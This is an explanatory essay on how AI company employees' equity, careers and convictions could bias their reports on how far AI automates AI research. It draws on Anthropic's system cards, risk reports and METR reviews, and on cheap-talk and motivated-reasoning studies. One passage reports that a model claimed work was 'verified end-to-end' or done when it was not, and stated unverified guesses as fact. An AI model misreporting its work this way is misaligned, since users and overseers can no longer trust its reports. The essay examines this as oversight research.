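# Self-interest and honesty in AI company employees' reports on the automation of AI R&D

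## What do AI companies report about automating their own research, and why does it rest on staff judgment?

AI R&D automation is the share of AI development work that AI does in place of people. The leading AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, and they publish assessments of how far this has gone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes most of this information in system cards and risk reports. A system card comes out with each new model and describes that model's tests and risks. A risk report comes out every three to six months and covers the company's models together, including some that it never releases, along with its security and other protections. Both now depend heavily on what Anthropic's own researchers think of the models they work with, and those researchers have a stake in the answer through their pay, careers and beliefs.

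AI that speeds up AI research matters for safety because it would give people less time to react to new capabilities, and perhaps less understanding of how the newest systems were developed. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) give both reasons in *When AI Builds AI*, their account of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center. The participants, who came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, disagreed widely about how likely a runaway acceleration was, but most accepted that it was possible. Toner and colleagues add that such an acceleration could happen in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until late.

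### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Two jobs make up most of AI R&D. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and assemble data. The jobs overlap, but the split is useful because, at the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineers' part. One successful researcher there told the others that a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, but he was speaking only of well-chosen tasks.

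How much AI helps can mean at least three things. The first is the share of the work that AI does, for which companies most readily quote a share of code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, according to the marketing blog Winsome Marketing's summary of an Anthropic Institute paper. The second is uplift, or how many times more a person produces with AI than without it. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the geometric mean of their answers was about four times. The third is how fast the company's models improve, and Anthropic put the effect on that pace at less than two times.

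These numbers are compatible. Suppose that writing code takes up half of an engineer's week, and that AI does 80% of the coding without taking any of the engineer's time. The week's work then takes 60% as long as it did before, so the uplift is about 1.7. Time spent reviewing the AI's code would reduce the uplift further.

More of the gain is lost between uplift and the overall pace of progress. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which, in a normal year, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, and computing power still grows threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold in the year to reach 81, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. So even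 in this simplified case, researchers must triple the pace of their own work to double the overall pace, and their experiments also need computing power.

The three measures also differ in how easy they are to observe. A company can calculate the share of AI-written code from its records. Estimating uplift requires guessing how long the same work would have taken without AI, and estimating the effect on pace requires making that guess for the whole company. The safety rules refer to the effect on pace, which is the hardest of the three to observe.

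### What the thresholds ask

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. It contains a capability threshold for AI R&D, that is, a level of ability that triggers further duties once a model reaches it. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of these holds:

- Its models could fully substitute for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
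- There is "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of progress. The company must observe or expect double the rate of improvement, compared both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest it sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.

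In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold into two levels, one of which was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The current wording sets a higher bar than that because it covers the whole research staff, including senior people.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set similar thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a "High" level at a model whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and a "Critical" level at fully automated AI R&D. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds at AI having substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates, and at AI being able to do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. Either company may have changed its wording since then.

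Crossing Anthropic's threshold brings expense and scrutiny but does not trigger an automatic halt. The clearest requirement is outside review. If a risk report covers a model over the threshold and its public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an opinion. Anthropic also has plans for this level, including ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical development work, and systematic checks for dangerous goals in its models. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further, saying that a developer at this level should be able to argue strongly that even top-tier states could not steal the model and that even its own chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

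Much of the wording leaves room for judgment. "Expect" and "plausible" are matters of opinion, and nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved in 2026 without AI. Whether a model could replace a research staff depends mainly on what the staff do all day, which they know best.

### Why tests no longer settle it

With earlier models, Anthropic could rely on a set of automated research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. A model that failed these tasks was very unlikely to accelerate research much, so Anthropic could rule out that danger. But passing them didn't prove that a model would accelerate research, because self-contained tasks with clear scores leave out a lot of what researchers do.

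Models then began to pass nearly all of the tasks. In February, Anthropic had already written in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it hoped to develop new methods, "especially as current methods saturate". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 shows that by June the model had passed the top human thresholds on all but one task. On one task it made a piece of code run about 431 times faster, and Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human effort. It fell short only on a compiler task, where it passed 85.3% of the complex tests against a threshold of 90%. In September, Anthropic did not run the suite for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

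With the tests gone, the main evidence is staff's daily use of the model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, as in the June one, Anthropic calls this the most significant factor in its decision. The company says its staff have used the model extensively in their own work and that it "does not seem close" to substituting for them, especially the relatively senior ones.

Some of the other evidence is fairly concrete. For the June card, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 and sorted the failures. In 41 of them the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. It told one user that a change was "verified end-to-end", but the change failed as soon as the user ran it. Outsiders can evaluate cases like these, but staff chose which ones to publish, and there is no matching sample of human work for comparison.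 The September card gives only a general description, without specific examples.

Anthropic has also built CoBench, a test of whether a model could replace its research staff. The model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past moment and must find the root cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace those staff would score at least 85%. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes scores from the August 2026 risk report on what appears to be this test: 50.3% for Mythos 5, 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview and 62.8% for an unreleased internal model. All three are well below 85%, though that threshold is itself an estimate. Staff impressions can also outweigh the score. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on CoBench than another model, Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic suggested that the result might be an artifact of the test,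 because its "qualitative sense" was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic may well be right, since Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations.

Anthropic measures the pace of progress with an index that combines many benchmark results into one number per model, a method adapted from the research group Epoch AI. Mythos 5.1 is above the old trend line by about the same margin as other recent models, which Anthropic takes to mean that there was a single jump in the spring of 2026 and no further acceleration. The index is the part of the case that depends least on anyone's impression, but it cannot show what caused the jump. Anthropic uses internal measures of acceleration to assess the cause. These mix productivity estimates with records of usage and output, and the company mostly keeps them from the public for competitive reasons. It concedes that these measures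 lag. It also reported less confidence in August than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests had saturated and it saw early signs of possible acceleration.

Outside evaluators have had the same difficulty. In June, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities with its own tasks. Its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI R&D. METR also ran a few tests itself, and the model fell short of experts on those that needed the most judgment, which matched the interviewed researcher's impression. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. This gives Anthropic's answer some independent support,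 but much of METR's evidence came from the same staff. METR also suspected that the fourfold uplift figure from April was too high.

### How an impression becomes a published finding

A researcher first forms a view of a new model by working with it before its release. That view may be wrong because of misperception, an honest error about how much AI helps. Misperception can occur without any motive, and before anyone has asked the researcher a question.

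The view then has to reach someone else, through a manager, a conversation or a staff survey. Anthropic has surveyed staff and followed up with some participants; METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey questions and details of the follow-up among the unpublished evidence that Anthropic shared. In an earlier review, METR (2026) warned that it is hard to get calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. Self-interest can affect an employee's answer, because the employee may have a preference about the result, may know who will read the answer, and may have to defend it to a colleague who wants the model released.

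Anthropic's internal experts then write the assessment. They decide which impressions are typical, which failures to mention and how much weight to give an inconvenient score. They are employees too, so they have the same personal stakes, and unlike a single survey answer, one drafter's choices can shift the whole finding. Colleagues review the draft for weak methods and gaps.

For a new model's system card, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, reviews the findings and makes the final determination. For a risk report, the chief executive and that officer decide together. Company interest bears most directly on this step, because the people who judge whether the evidence is adequate also decide whether development and release go ahead. The board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receive the decision afterward. Their approval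 is necessary only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

Anthropic also chooses what to remove from its risk report before publishing it. It commits to showing the complete report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. The check by outsiders is weaker, because external review is required only for models that Anthropic itself has concluded are over the AI R&D threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is under the threshold, the review that might catch the mistake isn't required. The Trust can request a review at any time, but thezvi notes that it had not done so as of the August 2026 report. METR did review the February report's section on automated R&D, though neither the threshold rule nor a Trust request had triggered a review.

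Governments are among the readers of these reports. Anthropic uses the same AI R&D threshold in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. A researcher's sense that the model is not yet as good as a colleague can therefore become part of what a company tells a regulator. The regulator has little to compare it with. Toner and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, the new transparency laws did not focus on signs of AI R&D automation, and that outside knowledge of it depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release.

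The public mostly sees only the final conclusion. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) told investors in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, and that the company believed its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. The claim about code is a count, but the claim about research speed is a judgment that had passed through everyone mentioned above.

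## What do researchers stand to gain or lose from the answer?

Almost everyone who contributes to Anthropic's assessments owns part of the company and does some of the work that its models may take over. Their shares give them a reason to report more automation, if investors reward it, while the risk to their own work gives them a reason to report less. Staff also have managers, reputations and convictions about AI, which can bias their reports in either direction. These stakes are fairly easy to establish, but it is much harder to show that they have changed anyone's answer.

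### Reasons to report less automation

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how Claude was changing their work, and interviewed 53 of them. One interviewee described "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Another felt optimistic in the short term but thought in the long term "AI will end up doing everything and make me and many others irrelevant". Many found it hard to say what their careers would look like in a few years. Others were less gloomy and planned to specialize further or spend more time on strategy. One felt very optimistic about the profession but feared for its junior members.

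An employee with that fear has a motive to tell the employer that the model still needs a lot of help. The survey shows little clear sign of this. Respondents estimated on average that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%, and 14% put the gain above 100%. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. A worried engineer would be comfortable reporting that Claude is very helpful but can't work alone, but that is also a plausible description of Claude Opus 4, one of the two best models available at the time.

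Anthropic warned that its survey may have the opposite bias. Respondents all worked for the company and weren't anonymous, so they may have inflated Claude's benefits. The sample was also partly self-selected. Sixty-eight people responded to posts on internal channels, and the other 64 were among 207 whom the researchers messaged directly.

Job losses at Anthropic are still only a possibility. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company had 3,000 employees. It had about 5,300 by the end of September 2026, so it hired quickly while Claude took over most of the coding. Staff elsewhere have more immediate reasons to worry. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people in May 2026, about a tenth of its workforce. A worker in China, quoted in Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on companies that force staff to use AI, deliberately left the AI's mistakes uncorrected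 for fear of being dismissed once it had learned the job. That is one anecdote, from someone who does not appear to work at an AI lab.

Automation can also hurt researchers who keep their jobs. AI companies pay a great deal for people with rare skills, and those people lose bargaining power if a model can do the same work. They may also find the work less satisfying. One Anthropic engineer with 25 years of programming experience called the change "the end of an era for me" and described feeling competent at coding as a core part of professional satisfaction.

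Researchers also have a stake in getting credit for ideas, though the evidence for this is thin. Anthropic's interviewees generally kept high-level thinking and design for themselves, and respondents reported the smallest productivity gains there. The interviewees may have wanted to keep the part of the work that earns the most credit, or the models of 2025 may have been bad at it. At least one engineer gave the credit to Claude. When designers were surprised by a complex interface the engineer had produced, the engineer replied, "No, Claude did this - I just prompted it".

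A finding of advanced automation could slow the researcher's own project. Anthropic's AI R&D threshold does not trigger a halt, but findings about other capabilities have held up work. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 because of what officials concluded about its capabilities, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks because of export controls. In September, early evidence of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability led OpenAI to tighten internal security, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). A researcher who wants to ship a model has reason to dislike a higher rating. So does the employer, and when both want the same answer, it is hard to tell the employee's self-interest from the company's.

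### Equity

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At that price its employees held an estimated $232 billion, or an average of about $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. Early hires' large holdings raise that average. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites outside estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million, and that 600 held more than $100 million. Since Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, the typical holding is probably closer to $10 million than to $44 million.

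Most of this wealth is recent. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and, according to MINT Research, at $965 billion in May 2026. The company's value rose about eightfold in the fourteen months before the listing, although some of the increase was new investors' money. By the end of the first day's trading, the company was worth nearly $1.8 trillion, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (2026).

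Much of the staff's equity consists of options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Employees held around 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion units of other equity. With the shares at $83, an average option is worth about $80 and gains about 5.2% when the share price rises 5%, so the options behave almost exactly like shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings. For at least the next few months, most of their wealth will rise and fall with the share price, which also gives them a reason not to criticize the company in public.

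This pushes toward overstating automation only if investors would welcome the news, and there is good reason to think they would. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of Anthropic's filing for its listing, the blogger Mowshowitz concludes that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If he is right, evidence that Claude can do a researcher's job would also be evidence that the plan is working. But the same finding could attract regulators and delay the next model's release, and investors might care more about that.

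Researchers' financial stake probably varies a lot between companies. OpenAI has not listed its shares yet, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives next year as the expected date, so its staff still have a listing price ahead of them. Google and Meta employees own shares in companies that earn most of their money from advertising, so a finding about research automation should move those share prices less, at least in percentage terms.

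### The wish to raise alarm

Some employees want outsiders to know how far automation has gone because they think it is dangerous. On July 28, 2026, staff of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing.

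The letter had 1,134 signatories at publication, all at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The Anthropic signatories were roughly a tenth of the company's staff. Of all the signatories, 267 signed anonymously, perhaps because they saw some risk in giving their names.

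Several signers supported the request with accounts of their own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic, wrote that "every month, more work is done by the models themselves" and that this had significantly sped up the company's progress. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, wrote code with suggestions from Claude a year earlier, but now gives only high-level instructions while Claude runs the experiments.

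Someone who wants governments to prepare has a reason to choose the higher end of an uncertain estimate. But these comments may just be accurate, and we would also expect a comment like Joseph's from an employee with a lot of equity, so the wording alone can't tell us which explanation is right. The signers also don't all lean the same way. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any governance tools would not be "expansive or excessive". A researcher who fears heavy-handed regulation more than fast progress has a political reason to report less automation.

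The employers also have interests at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic staff who signed the letter in July were therefore agreeing with their chief executive, who also signed. Brendan McCord, a critic of the letter, argued that its wording was so general that people who disagreed about what governments should do could all sign it. If so, the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much automation any one signer believes in.

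### What one answer is worth

Suppose that a finding of advanced automation would raise the value of a company's shares by 5%, but would also add 10 percentage points to an employee's chance of losing $800,000 in future pay, an expected loss of $80,000. An employee with $4 million in equity would gain $200,000 on the shares, for an expected net gain of $120,000. An employee with $1 million in equity would gain only $50,000 on the shares, for an expected net loss of $30,000. An employee with $1.6 million in equity would break even.

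A single answer rarely decides a finding, though. If this employee's answer has a 1% chance of changing the finding, the expected amounts are a hundredth as large, as the last column below shows. The last two rows use the same assumptions, but with holdings closer to those at Anthropic after its listing.

| Equity | Gain on shares | Expected loss of pay | Balance | Value of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
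| $1 million | $50,000 | $80,000 | −$30,000 | −$300 |
| $4 million | $200,000 | $80,000 | +$120,000 | +$1,200 |
| $10 million | $500,000 | $80,000 | +$420,000 | +$4,200 |
| $44 million | $2,200,000 | $80,000 | +$2,120,000 | +$21,200 |

On these assumptions, most Anthropic employees now have a financial reason to overstate automation. A few years ago, when their shares were worth far less, the same people would have stood to lose more in pay than to gain from their equity.

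The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If investors disliked the finding and the shares fell 5%, every employee in the table would have a reason to understate. If the $4 million in shares were all unvested, meaning that the employee would forfeit them on losing the job, there would be a 10% chance of losing $4.2 million in shares as well as the $800,000, and the gain of $120,000 would become a loss of $300,000. Two colleagues with the same number of shares could therefore have opposite interests because one joined earlier.

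What a person stands to gain from an answer depends as much on their influence over the finding as on their wealth. In a survey of more than a hundred people, one person's answer may have much less than a 1% chance of changing the finding, but the person who drafts the assessment has a far larger chance. Fore estimates that each Anthropic cofounder's shares are worth about $19.9 billion. A 5% rise would therefore be worth about $1 billion to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who shares the final decision on risk reports. The cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their personal gain, but a higher share price would still mean more money for the causes they choose.

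Some things an employee cares about are worth more to them than a few hundred dollars, even when their answer is unlikely to matter. Someone who thinks an honest warning could help prevent a catastrophe may consider even a 1% chance of influencing the result extremely valuable.

### Rewards closer to home

An employee can earn a good review, a manager's approval and a reputation for being skilled with AI through the answer itself, or the behavior that goes with it, even if the answer doesn't change the company's official finding. These rewards may therefore matter more to most staff than any effect on the share price.

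Meta is the best-documented case among the companies that build frontier models. Its head of human resources told staff that AI-driven impact would be a focus of their 2026 reviews, according to Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026). An employee later built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and listed the 250 who used the most tokens, the small units of text by which companies meter AI use. The leaders received titles such as "Token Legend". The top user used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would have cost some $1.4 million at the list price of a leading model. The leaderboard closed two days after it became public. Twenty-six employees have since sued Meta, alleging that it considered their token use and AI activity when choosing whom to lay off, and that it kept measuring these during sick and maternity leave.

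In September 2026, Meta told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact", according to *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites accounts in WIRED and The Information. The new review guidelines drop "usage of AI" as a criterion. A spokesperson called this a clarification and said that Meta had always judged people by their contributions, but some employees remember it differently.

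Amazon staff also ran pointless tasks to climb an internal ranking of AI activity. The company shut the ranking down and then told its engineers that usage was not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. Amazon concedes that the metrics are flawed but still uses them, according to Tilo (2026) in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*.

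The best measurement of how people respond to such targets comes from outside the AI industry. A large medical-device company required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that employees' totals clustered at the target, and that 31% of the queries were repeats or unrelated to work. The company later revised the incentives and cut the target to 100. Because its branches made the change at different times, the researchers could estimate the effect. Queries fell by 30%, and about 90% of that drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. So a fair part of the company's recorded AI use was just a response to the target.

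Those employees were inflating a count rather than giving a false opinion, but counts like these feed directly into claims about automation. One internet company in Shenzhen requires AI to generate more than 80% of its programmers' code, and anyone who falls short gets a worse quarterly review. Huxiu describes programmers there posting screenshots to complain that the system had counted their AI-written code as handwritten. Elsewhere, staff passed off proposals they had written themselves as AI output because their managers would not approve them otherwise. An estimate of AI's share of the work based on those records would be too high, for reasons unrelated to the employees' fear of losing credit to the AI.

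AI labs may not need formal targets to produce some of the same pressure. Kahn reports that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's median researcher was spending more than $600 a day running AI agents, while those at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. Where heavy use is seen as a sign of skill, a researcher who finds the agents unhelpful may hesitate to say so, since colleagues could blame the researcher instead of the agents. Some evidence suggests that engineers in general dislike being judged this way. Harness, a company that sells software for engineering teams, surveyed 700 engineers and managers in five countries, and more than half feared being individually evaluated on AI metrics. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Has Outpaced How Companies Measure Developer Productivity, Report Finds*, managers were nearly four times as likely as frontline developers to have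 no such concerns.

Local pressure can also work in the other direction. On a team that wants to release its model next month, the unpopular answer may be that the model can now replace a colleague. An employee on that team could have tens of millions of dollars in shares and still be thinking mainly about how the team will react.

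## How can a personal stake distort a report when nobody lies?

An employee can want a particular answer for any of these reasons without ever writing a false sentence. Some employees may be deliberately vague. Others may sincerely believe what suits them, or interpret an ambiguous question in a convenient way. Even if every answer is accurate, the overall result can be wrong because of who chose to respond or how a manager summarized the responses.

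### Staying vague on purpose

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a decision maker can learn from an expert who has an interest in the outcome. Only the expert knows the truth. The expert can send any message without penalty, and the decision maker cannot check it. The decision maker then settles on an estimate, knowing that the expert would like it to be somewhat higher than the truth.

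Suppose the truth is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Here 0 could mean AI does none of a company's research work, and 1 that it does all of it. The decision maker wants the estimate to match the truth, while the expert wants it to be 0.05 higher. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the estimate and the number they want.

An expert can't credibly report an exact number in this situation. If the decision maker believed every number, an expert who knew the truth was 0.60 would report 0.65. A decision maker who expected this would subtract 0.05, and the expert would then report 0.70. The expert always gains by exaggerating more than the decision maker expects, so the decision maker can't rely on the exact numbers.

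Vaguer messages can remove the expert's reason to misreport. Suppose the expert says only "low", "middle" or "high", and the decision maker picks the midpoint of the range that word covers. If the truth lies exactly on the border between two ranges, the expert must like both midpoints equally. Otherwise, the expert would do better by choosing the wrong word when the truth is near the border. The expert's preferred choice at the border, the border plus 0.05, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints.

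Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, derives what this implies for the widths. Neighboring ranges must differ by four times the bias, which is 0.2 here, and they get wider toward the end that the expert favors. Three ranges have widths of w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4, which add up to 1 if w is about 0.13. Four ranges are impossible, because the extra widths alone would come to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, more than the whole scale. So at most three distinct messages survive:

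| Message | The truth is between | Estimate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| High | 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

All three messages are true whenever the expert uses them, but "high" is the least informative because it covers more than half of all cases. An expert who knows that the truth is 0.45 would like an estimate of 0.50, but doesn't say "high" because that would lead to an estimate of 0.73, which is too far above 0.50. If "high" covered a narrower range just above the border, the estimate would be closer to 0.50 and the expert would say "high".

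For an employee who gains from a finding of advanced automation, "AI does a lot of our work" is therefore a vaguer message than "AI does very little." For an employee who fears being replaced, the ranges are reversed, becoming 0 to 0.53, 0.53 to 0.87, and 0.87 to 1, so that employee's least informative claim is that AI does little of the work.

Advice from an expert with a stake is still useful. In this example, it reduces the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. The expert can convey less information when the two people's interests are further apart. An expert who wants the estimate only 0.01 too high can use up to seven distinct messages, while one who wants it 0.25 too high can't convey anything.

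In experiments, people reveal more than this theory predicts. For *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) recruited 74 people, mostly undergraduates, to play a version of the game with a hidden number between −100 and 100. Senders wanted the receiver's guess to be 80 too high in half of the rounds and 40 too high in the rest. In theory, messages should be useless in the rounds with a gap of 80, and receivers should always guess 0. But across all rounds, the correlation between the guess and the hidden number was 0.47 when senders had to pick a number and 0.64 when they could write freely. Guesses were closer to the truth when the players' interests were closer, as Crawford and Sobel predicted.

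Earlier experiments found that senders tend to add something to the true number. If AI researchers do the same, a reader who knew the usual amount could subtract it. But outsiders don't know the amount, or even the direction, because some researchers have reasons to overstate automation and others have reasons to understate it.

### Believing the convenient answer

In motivated reasoning, a person's preference changes what they believe, so they report sincerely and are still wrong. Someone who shades an answer, by contrast, knows the truth and holds part of it back. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for motivated reasoning in 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms. The auditors read five cases that the accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half read that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside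 investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second 21%. The cases were hypothetical, so the auditors had nothing to gain by favoring anyone. They also had good reason to be careful, because they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

Moore and colleagues then tested whether people believe their own biased judgments. They put 112 people into groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller, each with an agent, negotiated the price of a company. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents each gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of the professors' figure. The sellers' agents still gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers'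 agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents guessed that their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

Some agents received a fixed fee, some a commission on the outcome, and some the chance of further business. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private valuations, whereas the side an agent was on had a large effect. This is weak evidence about equity, because there were only 56 agents and they had a few dollars at stake, not millions. But it suggests that an employee with no shares might still lean toward the employer's view, and so that company interest can affect what staff honestly believe without anyone instructing them.

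Unlike most researchers filling in a survey, the agents had also argued for one side before giving their private valuations. The comparison better fits staff who have publicly defended their employer or signed an open letter about the speed of automation. A long career may have a similar effect. Bazerman quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1983 that people assign more importance to an activity after devoting much of their lives to it, and that most such bias "cannot be described correctly as rooted in dishonesty". An AI researcher could overrate AI for this reason, and an engineer proud of their craft could overrate the part of it that AI can't yet do.

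### Definitions, volunteers and summaries

Some questions let respondents decide what the words mean. Suppose a model can do seven of an engineer's ten weekly tasks alone, but the other three used to take 60% of the engineer's time. The engineer can truthfully say that AI does 70% of the work, counting tasks, or 40%, counting hours.

Research on bargaining suggests that people tend to choose the meaning that suits them. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), participants played a bargaining game in which failure to agree led to a strike that cost both sides. Negotiators' views of a fair outcome favored their own side, and the stronger this bias was, the longer the strikes lasted. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence, and also reports it in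 real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. In a 1995 experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues found that people failed to settle more often when they knew which side they were on. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a replication of that experiment with largely similar results.

People can define a "replacement for a junior researcher" in different ways. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses a survey in which five of 16 Anthropic staff did not at first answer that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to become such a replacement within three months. Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk, and concluded that some had been "forecasting an easier or different threshold". That may well be true, but a respondent whose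 definition led to the reassuring answer would not have been asked to explain it.

The choice of whether to respond can also bias a survey. Suppose half of a company's 1,000 technical staff have an uplift of four and half have an uplift of two, so the average is three. If 20% of the high group responds but only 10% of the low group, the survey gets 100 answers of four and 50 of two, for an average of 3.3, even though every respondent told the truth. Self-interest could produce this pattern if worried staff prefer to stay silent, but so could enthusiasm for a new tool. The survey also misses people who have left the company, and they may have had different views about its progress.

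Finally, a personal stake can distort how answers are summarized. Anthropic's risk report stated that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one participant had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that the summary had counted a missing answer as a no, and it expected Anthropic to correct this. The mistake changed only one answer and may have been innocent, but it favored Anthropic's conclusion.

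Colleagues who share the writer's position may not catch a slanted summary when they review it. In the experiment with the $14 million company, the buyers and sellers wrote their own valuations first, and their agents could endorse these or suggest changes. Most of the changes the agents suggested made the valuation more extreme, and only 10% to 27% made it more moderate, depending on how the agents earned their fee. Those agents were helping a client bargain, so they had a reason to be extreme that reviewers of a risk report don't have.

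### Would asking more people help?

A second expert can make a report from an expert with a stake more reliable if the two are biased in opposite directions. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extended Crawford and Sobel's theory to two experts who speak in turn. If both want the estimate to be too high, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one. A 1999 draft gives the example of one expert who wants the estimate 0.025 too high and another who wants it about 0.11 too high. With the less biased expert alone, the average squared error is 0.0083. If both influence the estimate, the error is at least 0.0247, because each expert adjusts to what the other will say. The error would be 0.0081 if neither knew about the other, which is a reason to collect staff's answers separately.

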